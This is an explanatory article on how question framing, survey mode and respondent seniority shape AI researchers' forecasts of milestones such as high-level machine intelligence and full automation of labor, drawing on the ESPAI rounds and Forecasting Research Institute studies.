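# How survey method and seniority affect AI researchers' forecasts of AI milestones

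## What it means to ask a researcher for a probability

Since the early 2010s, several research groups have surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field. They ask how likely some outcome is, or when machines will reach a milestone, meaning a capability the surveyor has defined in advance, which can be as narrow as folding laundry or as broad as doing every job. Journalists and policy analysts tend to quote the result as a single year or percentage. That figure depends on the researchers' beliefs, but also on how the surveyors worded the question, chose respondents and combined the answers.

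The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, or ESPAI. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### Three points on a curve

In the simplest kind of question, the respondent gives one number. Some respondents to the 2023 ESPAI had to give the probability, with no time limit, that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or something about as bad. Others got a version limited to the next hundred years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods points out that a person's probability for all time has to be at least as high as their probability for the next hundred years.

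A question about timing involves many such probabilities. A researcher has one probability that a milestone will have arrived by 2030, another for 2031, and so on. The curve that plots these probabilities against the years is a cumulative distribution function, or CDF. It can level off but never fall, because a milestone that has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2031.

Take an invented researcher who gives a milestone an even chance of arriving in the next twenty years. If it doesn't, she gives it an even chance in the twenty years after that, and she spreads the chance within each stretch at the same steady rate. Her CDF is

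F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/20),

where t is the number of years from now. It passes through 50% at twenty years and 75% at forty.

A surveyor can't ask her for the whole curve, so he asks for a few points on it. In the fixed-years framing, he asks how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years, and she would say 29%, 50% and 82%. In the fixed-probabilities framing, he asks how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and she would say about 3, 20 and 66. All six answers lie on the same curve, and both framings include the point at 20 years and 50%. If she gave 29% for year 10 in one framing and put her 50% point at year 8 in the other, she would be contradicting herself, since a 50% chance by year 8 means at least a 50% chance by year 10.

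*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the first ESPAI round, describes the two framings as logically equivalent except that they sample the same CDF differently. Respondents do not treat them as equivalent. This is a framing effect, a difference in answers that comes from wording or format when the questions are logically equivalent or nearly so.

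Few respondents can contradict themselves in the way described above, because each normally sees only one version of the question. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a random half of the respondents got fixed years throughout (usually 10, 20 and 50) and the other half got fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%). The test of consistency is therefore whether the two halves produce roughly the same curve.

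The analyst then has to turn the three points back into a curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, first fits a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then aggregates the distributions. For the fitting step, the ESPAI papers use the gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for waiting times. Its density is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), so the shape k and the scale θ determine the curve. The 2016 analysis chose k and θ by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the three answers. The invented researcher's curve belongs to this family, with k = 1 and θ ≈ 28.9 years, so fitting either set of her answers would recover it, apart from rounding.

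A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's data points exactly. Every gamma curve also approaches 100% eventually, so none can represent the view of a respondent who thinks there is a fair chance that the milestone never arrives. Analysts can also aggregate the forecasts in several ways, and their choice affects the result.

### Two definitions of machines that can do everything

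Two very broad milestones recur in these surveys. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as the ESPAI defines it, arrives once machines without human help can do every task both better and at lower cost than people who do it for a living. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, respondents to both questions read instructions to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. Both milestones could therefore be reached before any employer had bought such a machine.

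The FAOL question explicitly excludes adoption, but this is easy to miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If professional analysts read the question that way, some respondents probably do too, a possibility that Grace and colleagues themselves raise.

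Whether HLMI and FAOL are the same event is open to argument. An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the two questions are also presented differently. People who get the HLMI question have to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, and people who get the FAOL question do not. The FAOL group first estimates when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) will be automated and then names an occupation they expect to be among the last to go, so they have spent several minutes thinking about concrete jobs before they reach the FAOL question.

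The label HLMI is also older than the ESPAI. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it in a 2012–2013 survey for any machine that can handle most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That bar is much lower, since it covers most professions instead of every task, requires parity with a typical person instead of superiority, and doesn't mention cost. Grace and colleagues based their 2016 definition on it, made it stricter, and warned that surveys with the looser version should yield earlier dates, all else being equal. The HLMI forecasts from the two surveys are therefore answers to different questions.

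For the narrower milestones, the 2023 respondents used a definition that counts a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it within a year, should it choose to. This definition has little to do with the economy.

### The main surveys

A survey's mode is the way it collects answers. The ESPAI uses a web questionnaire, emailed individually to each researcher, which took about 12 minutes in 2016. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities live in August and September 2025. An interviewer can explain a definition and ask what somebody meant, which a web form can't do, but then respondents don't all get exactly the same question. AI Impacts gets a little of this benefit while drafting its survey, by having test respondents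 say aloud what they think each question means as they answer it.

The table lists the surveys that matter most for comparing methods. The ESPAI counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran the 2019 survey and reported it in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). LEAP is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's eighth wave.

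| Survey | Date | Population | Respondents | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | Conference attendees, members of the Greek AI association, highly cited AI authors | 170 | Web questionnaire |
| ESPAI 2016 | May–June 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML | 352 | Web questionnaire |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Researchers who presented at NeurIPS and ICML, some of them recontacted from 2016 | 296 | Web questionnaire |
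| ESPAI 2022 | 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | Web questionnaire |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | Web questionnaire |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 1,580 | Web questionnaire |
| LEAP | Monthly; eighth wave April–May 2026 | AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, forecasters | A standing panel | Repeated web questionnaire |

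The 2016 respondents were 21% of the 1,634 authors the team contacted. For 2024, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. The 1,580 respondents are those left after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts sends most questions to a random 5–50% of respondents so that it can ask more questions without making the survey longer. In 2023 the HLMI forecast came from 1,714 people, the FAOL forecast from 774, and the forecast for each of 39 narrow tasks from around 250.

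The surveyed populations also differ. The first ESPAI round covered people who publish in machine learning, while LEAP includes economists and forecasters who may never have trained a model. The ESPAI also expanded its own pool from two publication venues to six between 2022 and 2023.

### When two samples differ in more than the method

Suppose someone interviews one group of researchers, sends a web survey to another, and gets a higher average probability from the interviews. Interviewing may not have pushed the answers up at all, as the following invented figures illustrate.

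Let every senior researcher put the probability of some outcome at 40% and every junior researcher at 20%, whichever way anyone asks them. Mode therefore has no effect at all. But senior people are easier to get for interviews and juniors are likelier to fill in web forms, so the interview sample is 80% senior and the web sample 20% senior. The two averages are

- interviews: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%
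- web survey: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 20% = 24%

The 12-point gap comes entirely from seniority. Seniority is a confound here, meaning a difference between the two groups of respondents that could explain a gap credited to the survey method. The spurious gap is larger with medians, which surveys often report. The middle person in the interview sample is a senior and the middle person in the web sample is a junior, so the medians are 40% and 20%, a gap of 20 points.

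An analyst who knows which respondents are senior can remove the gap by reweighting both samples so that seniors make up half of each. Both averages then become 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%. In the interview sample, this means giving each senior a weight of 0.625 and each junior a weight of 2.5.

Reweighting corrects only for recorded traits. If the people who agree to an interview are more worried about the outcome than colleagues of the same age, adjusting for seniority won't remove that bias. Reweighting is also a problem in small samples. In an interview study with 25 participants, an 80/20 split between seniors and juniors leaves five juniors, and weighting the two groups equally gives those five people half of the total weight.

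Random assignment avoids most of the confusion between effects of the question and differences among respondents. AI Impacts gives fixed years to a random half of its respondents and fixed probabilities to the other half. The two halves have about the same mix of seniority, worry and other traits, measured or not, so a sizeable difference between their answers has to come from the question. When separate studies are compared, the difference could also come from who responded.

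*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event gave far higher probabilities of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment than AI researchers had given in the 2023 ESPAI. The event question was adapted from the ESPAI, but the paper lists several differences between the surveys. The audience had chosen to attend and came from a different population. The event question added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". The audience picked from ranges, while the researchers typed in a number, and the surveys were more than two years apart. These are at least five possible explanations for the gap, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

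### A different answer is not yet a better one

People who argue about survey methods often confuse three questions that need different evidence. One is whether a method changes the answer a given person gives. Random assignment answers this fairly well for question wording. It could do the same for survey mode if someone randomly assigned half of a willing sample to interviews and half to a web form.

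The survey method may also affect who answers. This can cause non-response bias, the error that arises when people who reply hold different views from those who don't. In 2016 Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 399 researchers who had not responded and found only small differences from the respondents in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. They acknowledge that the two groups could still differ in traits they didn't measure. Zhang and colleagues recontacted some of the 2016 respondents, so they could see how those individuals had changed their minds. Comparing two fresh samples would have mixed changes of mind with changes in who was surveyed.

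Finding out whether a method makes forecasts more accurate is much harder, because it requires knowing what happened. If two framings produce different curves, at least one must be inaccurate, but the difference doesn't show which. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on whether fixed years or fixed probabilities lead to more accurate predictions, so they gave the two equal weight. Equal weighting is reasonable without such guidance, but it isn't evidence that the average is closer to the truth.

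One outcome also reveals little about whether a probability was sound, since a forecast of 40% is not refuted whether or not the event occurs. The usual test is calibration: among all the events to which a group gave 70%, about 70% should come true. This takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues name the lack of them among the field's main weaknesses. Short-range forecasts can be checked sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, reviews a survey on AI progress in 2025 after that year had ended. The ESPAI's narrower milestones can also be checked as their dates arrive, but forecasts of HLMI and FAOL cannot yet be scored.

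## The AI Impacts surveys: asking for years or for probabilities

The ESPAI is a good place to study how question format changes forecasts, because AI Impacts randomizes the format within a single sample.

### Two random draws

The first random draw determines whether a respondent is asked for probabilities or years. For retail salespeople, the respondent estimates either the chance that machines could fully take over the job within 10 years or how many years it will take for that chance to reach 10%. Grace and colleagues kept each person on one framing to minimize confusion. This also prevents respondents from adjusting their answers under one framing to match those under the other.

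The second draw determines which broad milestone the respondent forecasts, HLMI or FAOL. For HLMI, the longest horizon in the fixed-years form is 40 years instead of the usual 50.

Read literally, FAOL's definition is slightly easier to meet than HLMI's. It requires only that suitable machines "could be built" for each occupation, even if none exist yet, and occupations cover only the tasks that people do for a living. A respondent who followed both definitions exactly would therefore date FAOL no later than HLMI.

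The questions leading up to the FAOL question, by contrast, push forecasts later. As Grace and colleagues describe them, respondents first name an occupation likely to be among the last automated and estimate when that will happen. They can't coherently give an earlier date for full automation. The HLMI question doesn't set a comparable earliest date.

### Fixed years produce later dates

In 2023, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities half said HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. The median respondent in the fixed-years half gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. The 20-year answers allow the most direct comparison because they need no curve-fitting, and they differ by 20 percentage points even though the sample was split at random.

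The published forecasts show the same ratio. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves, which gives a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years (2040) for the fixed-probabilities half and after 34 years (2057) for the fixed-years half. The survey's headline date of 2047 comes from mixing the two halves in equal parts.

Asking for probabilities by fixed years produced systematically later predictions than asking for years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the result is very unlikely to be a fluke of one sample.

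The 17-year gap between the halves is larger than the 13 years by which the combined HLMI forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Framing doesn't explain that movement, because AI Impacts used both framings in both years, so the effect should largely cancel. The team also tested the change within the fixed-probabilities half alone and found it significant (p = .0001), using Yuen's test, which compares averages after trimming the most extreme answers from each end. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is below the 37 years from the whole 2022 sample.

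Comparing surveys that used different framings can be misleading. If one team asks about fixed years and another later asks about fixed probabilities, an effect of this size could halve the expected wait for HLMI between the two surveys, even if no researcher had changed their mind.

Neither version of the 2023 paper explains why asking about fixed years produces later dates. Part of the difference in the published figures could come from extrapolation. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities half state the year by which they give a milestone a 50% chance, but those in the fixed-years half may never mention one. For example, answers of 10%, 19% and 41% at 10, 20 and 50 years fit a curve that assumes a constant annual chance. That curve reaches 50% after about 66 years, 16 years past the last date on the form. This figure depends on the analyst's choice of curve, and another type of curve that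 fits the three answers nearly as well could give a different one.

Extrapolation can't be the main cause for HLMI, though, since the 20-point difference at year 20 is already there in the raw answers. The wording of the fixed-probabilities form may influence respondents, because asking when the chance will reach 50% and then 90% presupposes that it will get that high. Respondents who doubt that the milestone will ever arrive have to enter an enormous number or accept the premise, whereas on the fixed-years form they can write 5% three times. This would push the dates in the observed direction. It is a conjecture, which could be tested by adding a "never" box to the fixed-probabilities form.

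### All tasks long before all occupations

The framing effect is much smaller than the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task (HLMI) by 2047, but didn't reach a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable (FAOL) until 2116.

The same ordering appears in every round. The first three rows below come from Grace and colleagues. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's coverage of that round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the dates in the table, with waits counted from the survey year.

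| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years | FAOL wait as a multiple of HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap between the expected arrival of HLMI and FAOL, measured in years, has nearly halved since 2022. The ratio of the two waits has kept growing, however, because the wait for HLMI has shrunk proportionally more. Respondents expected FAOL to take somewhat under three times as long as HLMI in 2016, and about four times as long by the end of 2024.

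Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast wait for HLMI fell 37%, from 38 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell 35%, from 142 years to 93. Grace and colleagues also tested the FAOL change in the fixed-probabilities half, where it was significant (p = .0052). The similar drops look like a single change of opinion that affected both forecasts, despite their very different time scales. But from 2016 to 2022 the HLMI wait got shorter while the FAOL wait got longer, which doesn't fit that explanation.

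Headlines mostly give one side of the gap. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* led with 37 years until a 50% chance of HLMI, and acknowledged in parentheses that leaving out the FAOL answers biased the figure. It also described the HLMI timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016. That is true of the wait, which fell from 45 years to 37, but the change looks smaller when given as a date, which moved two years, from 2061 to 2059. A later correction to the code and data cleaning changed 2059 to 2060.

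Adamczewski found evidence that others have reported the HLMI numbers far more widely than the FAOL numbers, and argues that the lack of a single headline result allowed selective interpretation. Sarma and colleagues give both in their review, but they treat 2047 as the survey's central estimate and FAOL as a different, more demanding event. A reader who thinks the two questions are about nearly the same thing would have to conclude that the survey's answer lies between the 2040s and the 2110s.

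### What could produce a gap of seventy years

Grace and colleagues list several possible explanations for the gap but say they do not know what accounts for it, and Portfolio reports that they were still unsure after the 2024 round. The randomization shows that the HLMI and FAOL packages produce different answers. It does not show which part of the package is responsible, because the definition, the assumption about science and the preceding questions all change together. Some of the possible explanations can still be checked against the survey's published numbers.

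Start with the assumption that science continues undisturbed. Respondents who fear a war, a collapse or a ban on research have to set that fear aside for HLMI, and they can include it for FAOL. The published dates allow a rough test. The 2023 HLMI forecast reaches 10% after about 4 years and 50% after 24, which is close to a curve with a steady chance per year,

H(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/24).

It is hard to see how fear of disruption could explain most of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. By year 93, when FAOL reaches 50%, the HLMI curve H(t) is at about 93%. If disruption explained the whole gap, and each respondent simply multiplied H(t) by the chance that science escapes disruption, that chance would have to be about 54%. Respondents would then have to see a 46% chance of a disruption bad enough to stop automation for good. The early part of the curve also fits badly. Multiplying H(t)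 by 0.54 gives 10% after about 7 years, around 2030, but the actual FAOL forecast reaches 10% only in 2037. Letting the danger build up gradually makes the fit worse, because the early HLMI probabilities would hardly be reduced. The 46% is approximate, since the calculation extends the HLMI curve well beyond its published points.

Another possible explanation is that respondents read the FAOL question as asking when employers will actually replace their workers. Both questions include the instruction to think about feasibility, so the word "occupation" would have to make respondents disregard it where the word "task" does not. This is plausible. The survey team noticed the possibility while testing the questions, and Sarma and colleagues published the same interpretation. However, a simple version, in which respondents add a fixed number of years for adoption to their HLMI date, is hard to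 reconcile with the results. It would make every point on the curve later by the same number of years, but FAOL is only ten years later than HLMI at the 10% point (2037 against 2027) and 69 years later at the 50% point. Respondents would need to be extremely uncertain about how long adoption takes, or only some of them would have to be misreading the question.

A third suggestion is that respondents may think of physical work, such as plumbing and nursing, when they read "occupation", and of things done at a computer when they read "task". The survey has direct evidence on this, because respondents wrote down an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. The largest category of answers was computer and mathematical jobs (91), which are close to the researchers' own work. Next were the life, physical and social sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management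 (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). Healthcare and some scientific jobs involve physical work, but construction and repair are not in the top five.

The forecasts for narrow tasks are consistent with this. The 2023 respondents gave an even chance that AI could feasibly install the electrical wiring in a new home in 17 years. That is earlier than their forecasts for proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal (22 years) or solving long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems (27 years). All three are far short of 93 years, so physical work seems unlikely to account for much of the delay, unless respondents had much harder physical jobs in mind than wiring a house.

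Respondents are also asked about their own job before they reach the FAOL question. They have just forecast the automation of five occupations, including AI researcher and a job chosen because it is hard to automate.

This may matter because full automation requires every occupation, including the slowest, to be automatable, and a person who has just considered several jobs one at a time can more easily notice that. If five occupations each follow the curve H(t), each has an even chance of being automatable within 24 years. The chance that all five are automatable by then is also 50% if they depend on the same breakthrough, but it is one in 32 if each depends on a separate breakthrough, and it then takes about 71 years to reach 50%.

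So a respondent who starts treating the obstacles as separate can move from 24 years to something like the FAOL date without becoming more pessimistic about any single job. The same reasoning applies to "every task", but the HLMI question doesn't prompt respondents to go through the tasks. This is the best candidate explanation on the list, though it doesn't fit perfectly either. With five separate obstacles, the chance of full automation would reach 10% only after about 34 years, while the published FAOL curve reaches 10% after 14. A mixture of respondents who reason this way and respondents who don't would come closer to the published curve.

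Finally, researchers may not have settled beliefs about such distant events, and may form an answer only when asked. The record since 2016 supports this. Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, while according to Grace and colleagues, the forecasts for 15 of the 18 narrow tasks they compared moved later, as did those for truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson. The two rounds had largely different respondents, but it is hard to see how a single coherent view of the future could change in this way.

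Unstable beliefs alone can't explain the gap. If people were merely making up numbers, the errors would go in both directions and the random groups would average out to about the same date. But FAOL has come out later in all four rounds. Instability explains why a change of wording can move the answers so far, but something in the FAOL questions must also be making them later.

AI Impacts could test most of these differences separately with the randomization it already uses. One group would get the HLMI question after giving dates for the five occupations. Another would get the FAOL question with no occupations before it, and a third would get FAOL with the assumption about undisturbed science. If asking about occupations first moved the HLMI forecast toward the end of the century, question order would be the cause. If the forecast stayed in the 2040s, the word "occupation" itself would become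 a more plausible cause.

### Other changes of wording

Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed much the same population in 2019, asked when somebody would have achieved a milestone and made it public, whereas the ESPAI asks when it will be "feasible". The two dates can be years apart, because labs may never attempt a feasible task or may keep a success secret. A respondent with a fixed view of the technology should therefore give the same date or a later one under Zhang and colleagues' wording. Later dates in their survey wouldn't be a framing effect in the strict sense, since the two questions are not equivalent.

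The difference between fixed-year and fixed-probability forecasts doesn't appear in every survey. Dreksler and colleagues (2025) compared the two framings in forecasts of when AI systems will have subjective experience and found no significant difference (p = .882). This result alone doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because that depends on how precisely the study could measure the difference. But if the effect came purely from how people convert between years and probabilities, it should appear for any distant and uncertain event. Its absence here would suggest that the subject matters too. Respondents may treat a question about consciousness, where there is no performance trend to extend, differently from one about what machines can do.

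Not every small edit to the ESPAI changes the answers. In 2023 the team asked some respondents how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and for half of them it added an example about reducing bias to the definition of such research. The two halves answered almost identically (p = .564, with 1,329 respondents). Wording probably has less effect on an opinion given on a five-point scale than on an open-ended estimate of a year.

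The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more radical change, which is to avoid asking about the future at all. He asked researchers how far their own subfield had come toward human-level ability over a past period, and then extended that pace. If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in T years, the rest will take

T × (1 − f) / f

more years at the same speed. Someone who thinks that 20 years of work covered 10% of the distance is implying another 180 years, perhaps without noticing. The answers Hanson collected implied much later dates than researchers give when asked directly.

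The ESPAI includes a question of this kind, in which respondents estimated how much of the path to human-level performance their area had covered since they started working in it. In the 2023 round, the median projection was 19 years, slightly shorter than the 24 years from the direct HLMI question and much shorter than the 93 years for FAOL. Asking about past progress therefore does not reliably produce later dates.

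The 19-year projection typically rests on short experience, since the median respondent had worked in their area for only 5 years, and a small change in f changes the result a lot. With T = 5, an answer of 20% implies 20 more years and an answer of 10% implies 45. The projection also assumes a constant pace, although 60% of the 2023 respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% thought it had been faster in the first half. If the acceleration continued, 19 years would be too long. However, the projection is for one area at a time, and HLMI requires success in every area, including the slowest, so it should arrive later than success in the median area.

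### Which framing is closer to the truth

Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate. They count the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts in general, because if seemingly unimportant changes to a question can change the answer this much, even an average of many forecasts is of doubtful accuracy.

Scoring the two framings would require milestones whose forecast dates have passed. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. On the 2023 medians for HLMI within 20 years, the fixed-probabilities half would score 0.25 whether or not HLMI exists by 2043, while the fixed-years half would score 0.49 if it does and 0.09 if it doesn't. The outcome of a single event can therefore determine which framing scores better, so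 a useful comparison needs many events.

AI Impacts has released anonymized answers that include forecasts for many narrow tasks in both framings. The ten-year forecasts from the first round, in mid-2016, fell due in mid-2026 and can be checked. But the tasks are not independent tests of the framings. If AI advances faster than researchers expected, most of the tasks will arrive early together, and the framing that gives earlier dates will be more accurate on nearly all of them. Similarly, if AI advances slowly, the fixed-years framing will be more accurate on nearly all of them. Neither result would show that one way of asking draws out better judgment.

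Scoring the forecasts also requires deciding when each task became feasible. This is difficult under the ESPAI's definition, which depends on what a lab could have done within a year rather than on what any lab did. The team kept all the 2016 tasks in the later rounds, whether or not it thought machines had already managed them, so some respondents were probably giving future dates for tasks that others would have counted as done. Forecasts made under Zhang and colleagues' wording are easier to score because a public achievement leaves a dated record.

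## Answers given as one-in-X odds or as predicted panel votes

Half of the ESPAI sample answers in percentages, and the other half is given percentages in the question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert surveys, has also tried two less common forms of answer. When it had people in one survey state risks as "1 in X", their median estimate of the risk of human extinction fell by a factor of 750,000. In LEAP, it asked experts to predict how the panel would later vote, and at first it reported the predicted votes as probabilities.

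### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The one-in-X survey grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran in 2022. Experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments) estimated the chance that humanity will die out by 2100. For comparison, the institute put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates it recruited on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The graduates came mostly from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams.

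The graduates first answered in percentages. The institute then went back to the same group and showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time the graduates gave their answers as "1 in X".

| Group | Form of answer | Median for extinction by 2100, any cause | Median for extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
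|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | Percentage | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates | Percentage | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, second survey | 1 in X, after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

Since 5% is 1 in 20, the estimate for any cause fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, and the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, and his colleagues published the result in 2023. He explained the thinking behind it in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

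The median can drop this much without everyone's estimate dropping by as much. In a hypothetical group of 100 respondents, 49 write 1% and 51 write 5%. When they answer in odds, the 49 who wrote 1% and two of the others write 1 in 15 million, while the remaining 49 write 1 in 20, which is still 5%. The median falls from 5% to 1 in 15 million, although those last 49 people gave the same answer both times.

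The median for AI is a similar fraction of the median for all causes in both forms, at two-fifths in percentages and half in odds. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide, but this is consistent with respondents having some sense of AI's share of the danger and very little sense of how large the danger was.

Karger gave a similar explanation, telling Rodriguez and Harris that people who name a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. His example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. In his paraphrase, she said on a *New York Times* podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%.

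### Examples and odds changed together

Unlike in the first survey, respondents in the second saw a list of examples and answered in odds. Either change could have lowered the estimates. In everyday life, people mostly see odds used for rare events such as lottery wins, while percentages tend to make them think of whole numbers between 1 and 99. The list let respondents compare extinction with the examples, and the median answer was just beyond the 1-in-10-million example.

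A later survey by the institute suggests that the list of examples affected answers a good deal. When the team removed the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest remaining number. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk was very low. In the second case, the number they gave would depend on which examples the team had included.

To separate the two causes, a survey would need to randomly assign respondents to four groups, asking for percentages or odds, with or without examples. Using people who had not already given an estimate would also remove another possible influence, since being asked again may suggest to people that their first answer was wrong.

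Examples can also push estimates up. Karger tried the method on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the right answer of around 1 in 50,000. Karger said he didn't know whether the example would help people on average.

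Researchers can test which forms of question get more accurate answers by asking about rare events with known frequencies. In 2024 Pavel Atanasov was leading such an experiment for the institute, and the first few hundred participants were more accurate with some forms of question than with others. Karger wasn't sure this would hold in a larger sample. The institute had already put better ways of eliciting low probabilities on its research agenda in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

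There is little evidence on whether the effect replicates. Katja Grace wrote in the AI Impacts FAQ that, to her knowledge, it had been observed only once. The survey with the shortened list is a partial repeat by the same team. As of September 2024, Karger's team had not tried the method on experts or superforecasters, the people whose percentages get quoted.

### The three ESPAI extinction questions

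Critics of the ESPAI have used the one-in-X result to argue that its median of 5% for extinction is an artifact of asking for percentages. The 5% figure comes from several questions. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three wordings of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What causes the outcome | Time limit | Median, 2023 |
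|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 10% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 5% |

AI Impacts lists the medians separately from the question wordings. If both lists are in the same order, the 10% median belongs to the loss-of-control wording. Every respondent also got a question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", and the median answer was again 5%.

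The 10% is odd because extinction from losing control of AI systems can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, which includes it. Different people answered the two questions, and perhaps naming a particular cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

The two medians of 5% are consistent with each other, at least for people who think nearly all the danger falls within the next century. But the medians would also match if many respondents wrote 5% for any outcome they thought unlikely but serious, without paying much attention to the time limit. Grace describes the finding of at least 5% as robust across question variants, and it is robust to these changes of wording. Respondents answered every variant with a percentage, though, so the agreement between variants can't show what researchers would say if asked for odds.

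### Testing Grace's reply

Grace thinks the one-in-X result is unlikely to be a big problem for the ESPAI. One of her arguments is that somebody whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally round to 0% or 1% and would be unlikely to enter 5%.

This makes rounding an unlikely explanation, but the form of the question could still affect the researchers' median. The college graduates' median was 5% in one form and 1 in 15 million in the other, so something other than rounding can produce such a gap.

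Her argument from the rest of the distribution is better. Many researchers gave answers such as 10% and 50%. It would be strange if they meant what they wrote while those who wrote 5% really meant less than 1%, because hardly anybody would then have a real estimate near 5%.

The median answer would become tiny only if some people who wrote 5% or more also had a tiny chance in mind. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile for the three extinction questions combined is 5%, the same as the median, so at most 45% of respondents wrote anything lower. Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% might be better represented by tiny fractions of a percent. In the worst case, the full 45% wrote less than 5% and all of them meant a tiny chance. The median would then become tiny if another 5% of the sample meant the same, which is one in eleven of the people who wrote 5% or more. If only 35% of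 respondents had written less than 5%, that share would be almost one in four.

So a fairly small share of loose answers could lower the median, but the average is much less sensitive to them. In the worst case above, with the extra 5% coming from people who wrote exactly 5%, the average would fall by less than 2.5 percentage points. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that a sizeable share of researchers see a serious risk than it is of what the median researcher believes.

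Grace also argues that people who think about the subject for longer would come across examples of other rare events, and should then lower their estimates drastically if the effect were real and lasting. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. But this compares different people, some of whom may have thought about the subject because it already worried them. Few are likely to have compared their estimate with a list of rare events such as being killed by lightning or a newborn becoming president.

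Finally, she argues that even if the effect were widespread, the very low answers wouldn't necessarily be more reliable. This seems right, especially since the choice of examples affects those answers so much.

This evidence doesn't show how AI researchers would answer a one-in-X question. The format may well affect them less than the public, because many already have a view. However, the effect on the public was so large that a much weaker one would still matter. An effect half as strong, measured in orders of magnitude, would turn 5% into about 1 in 17,000. AI Impacts could test this by sending a one-in-X version to a random part of its next sample.

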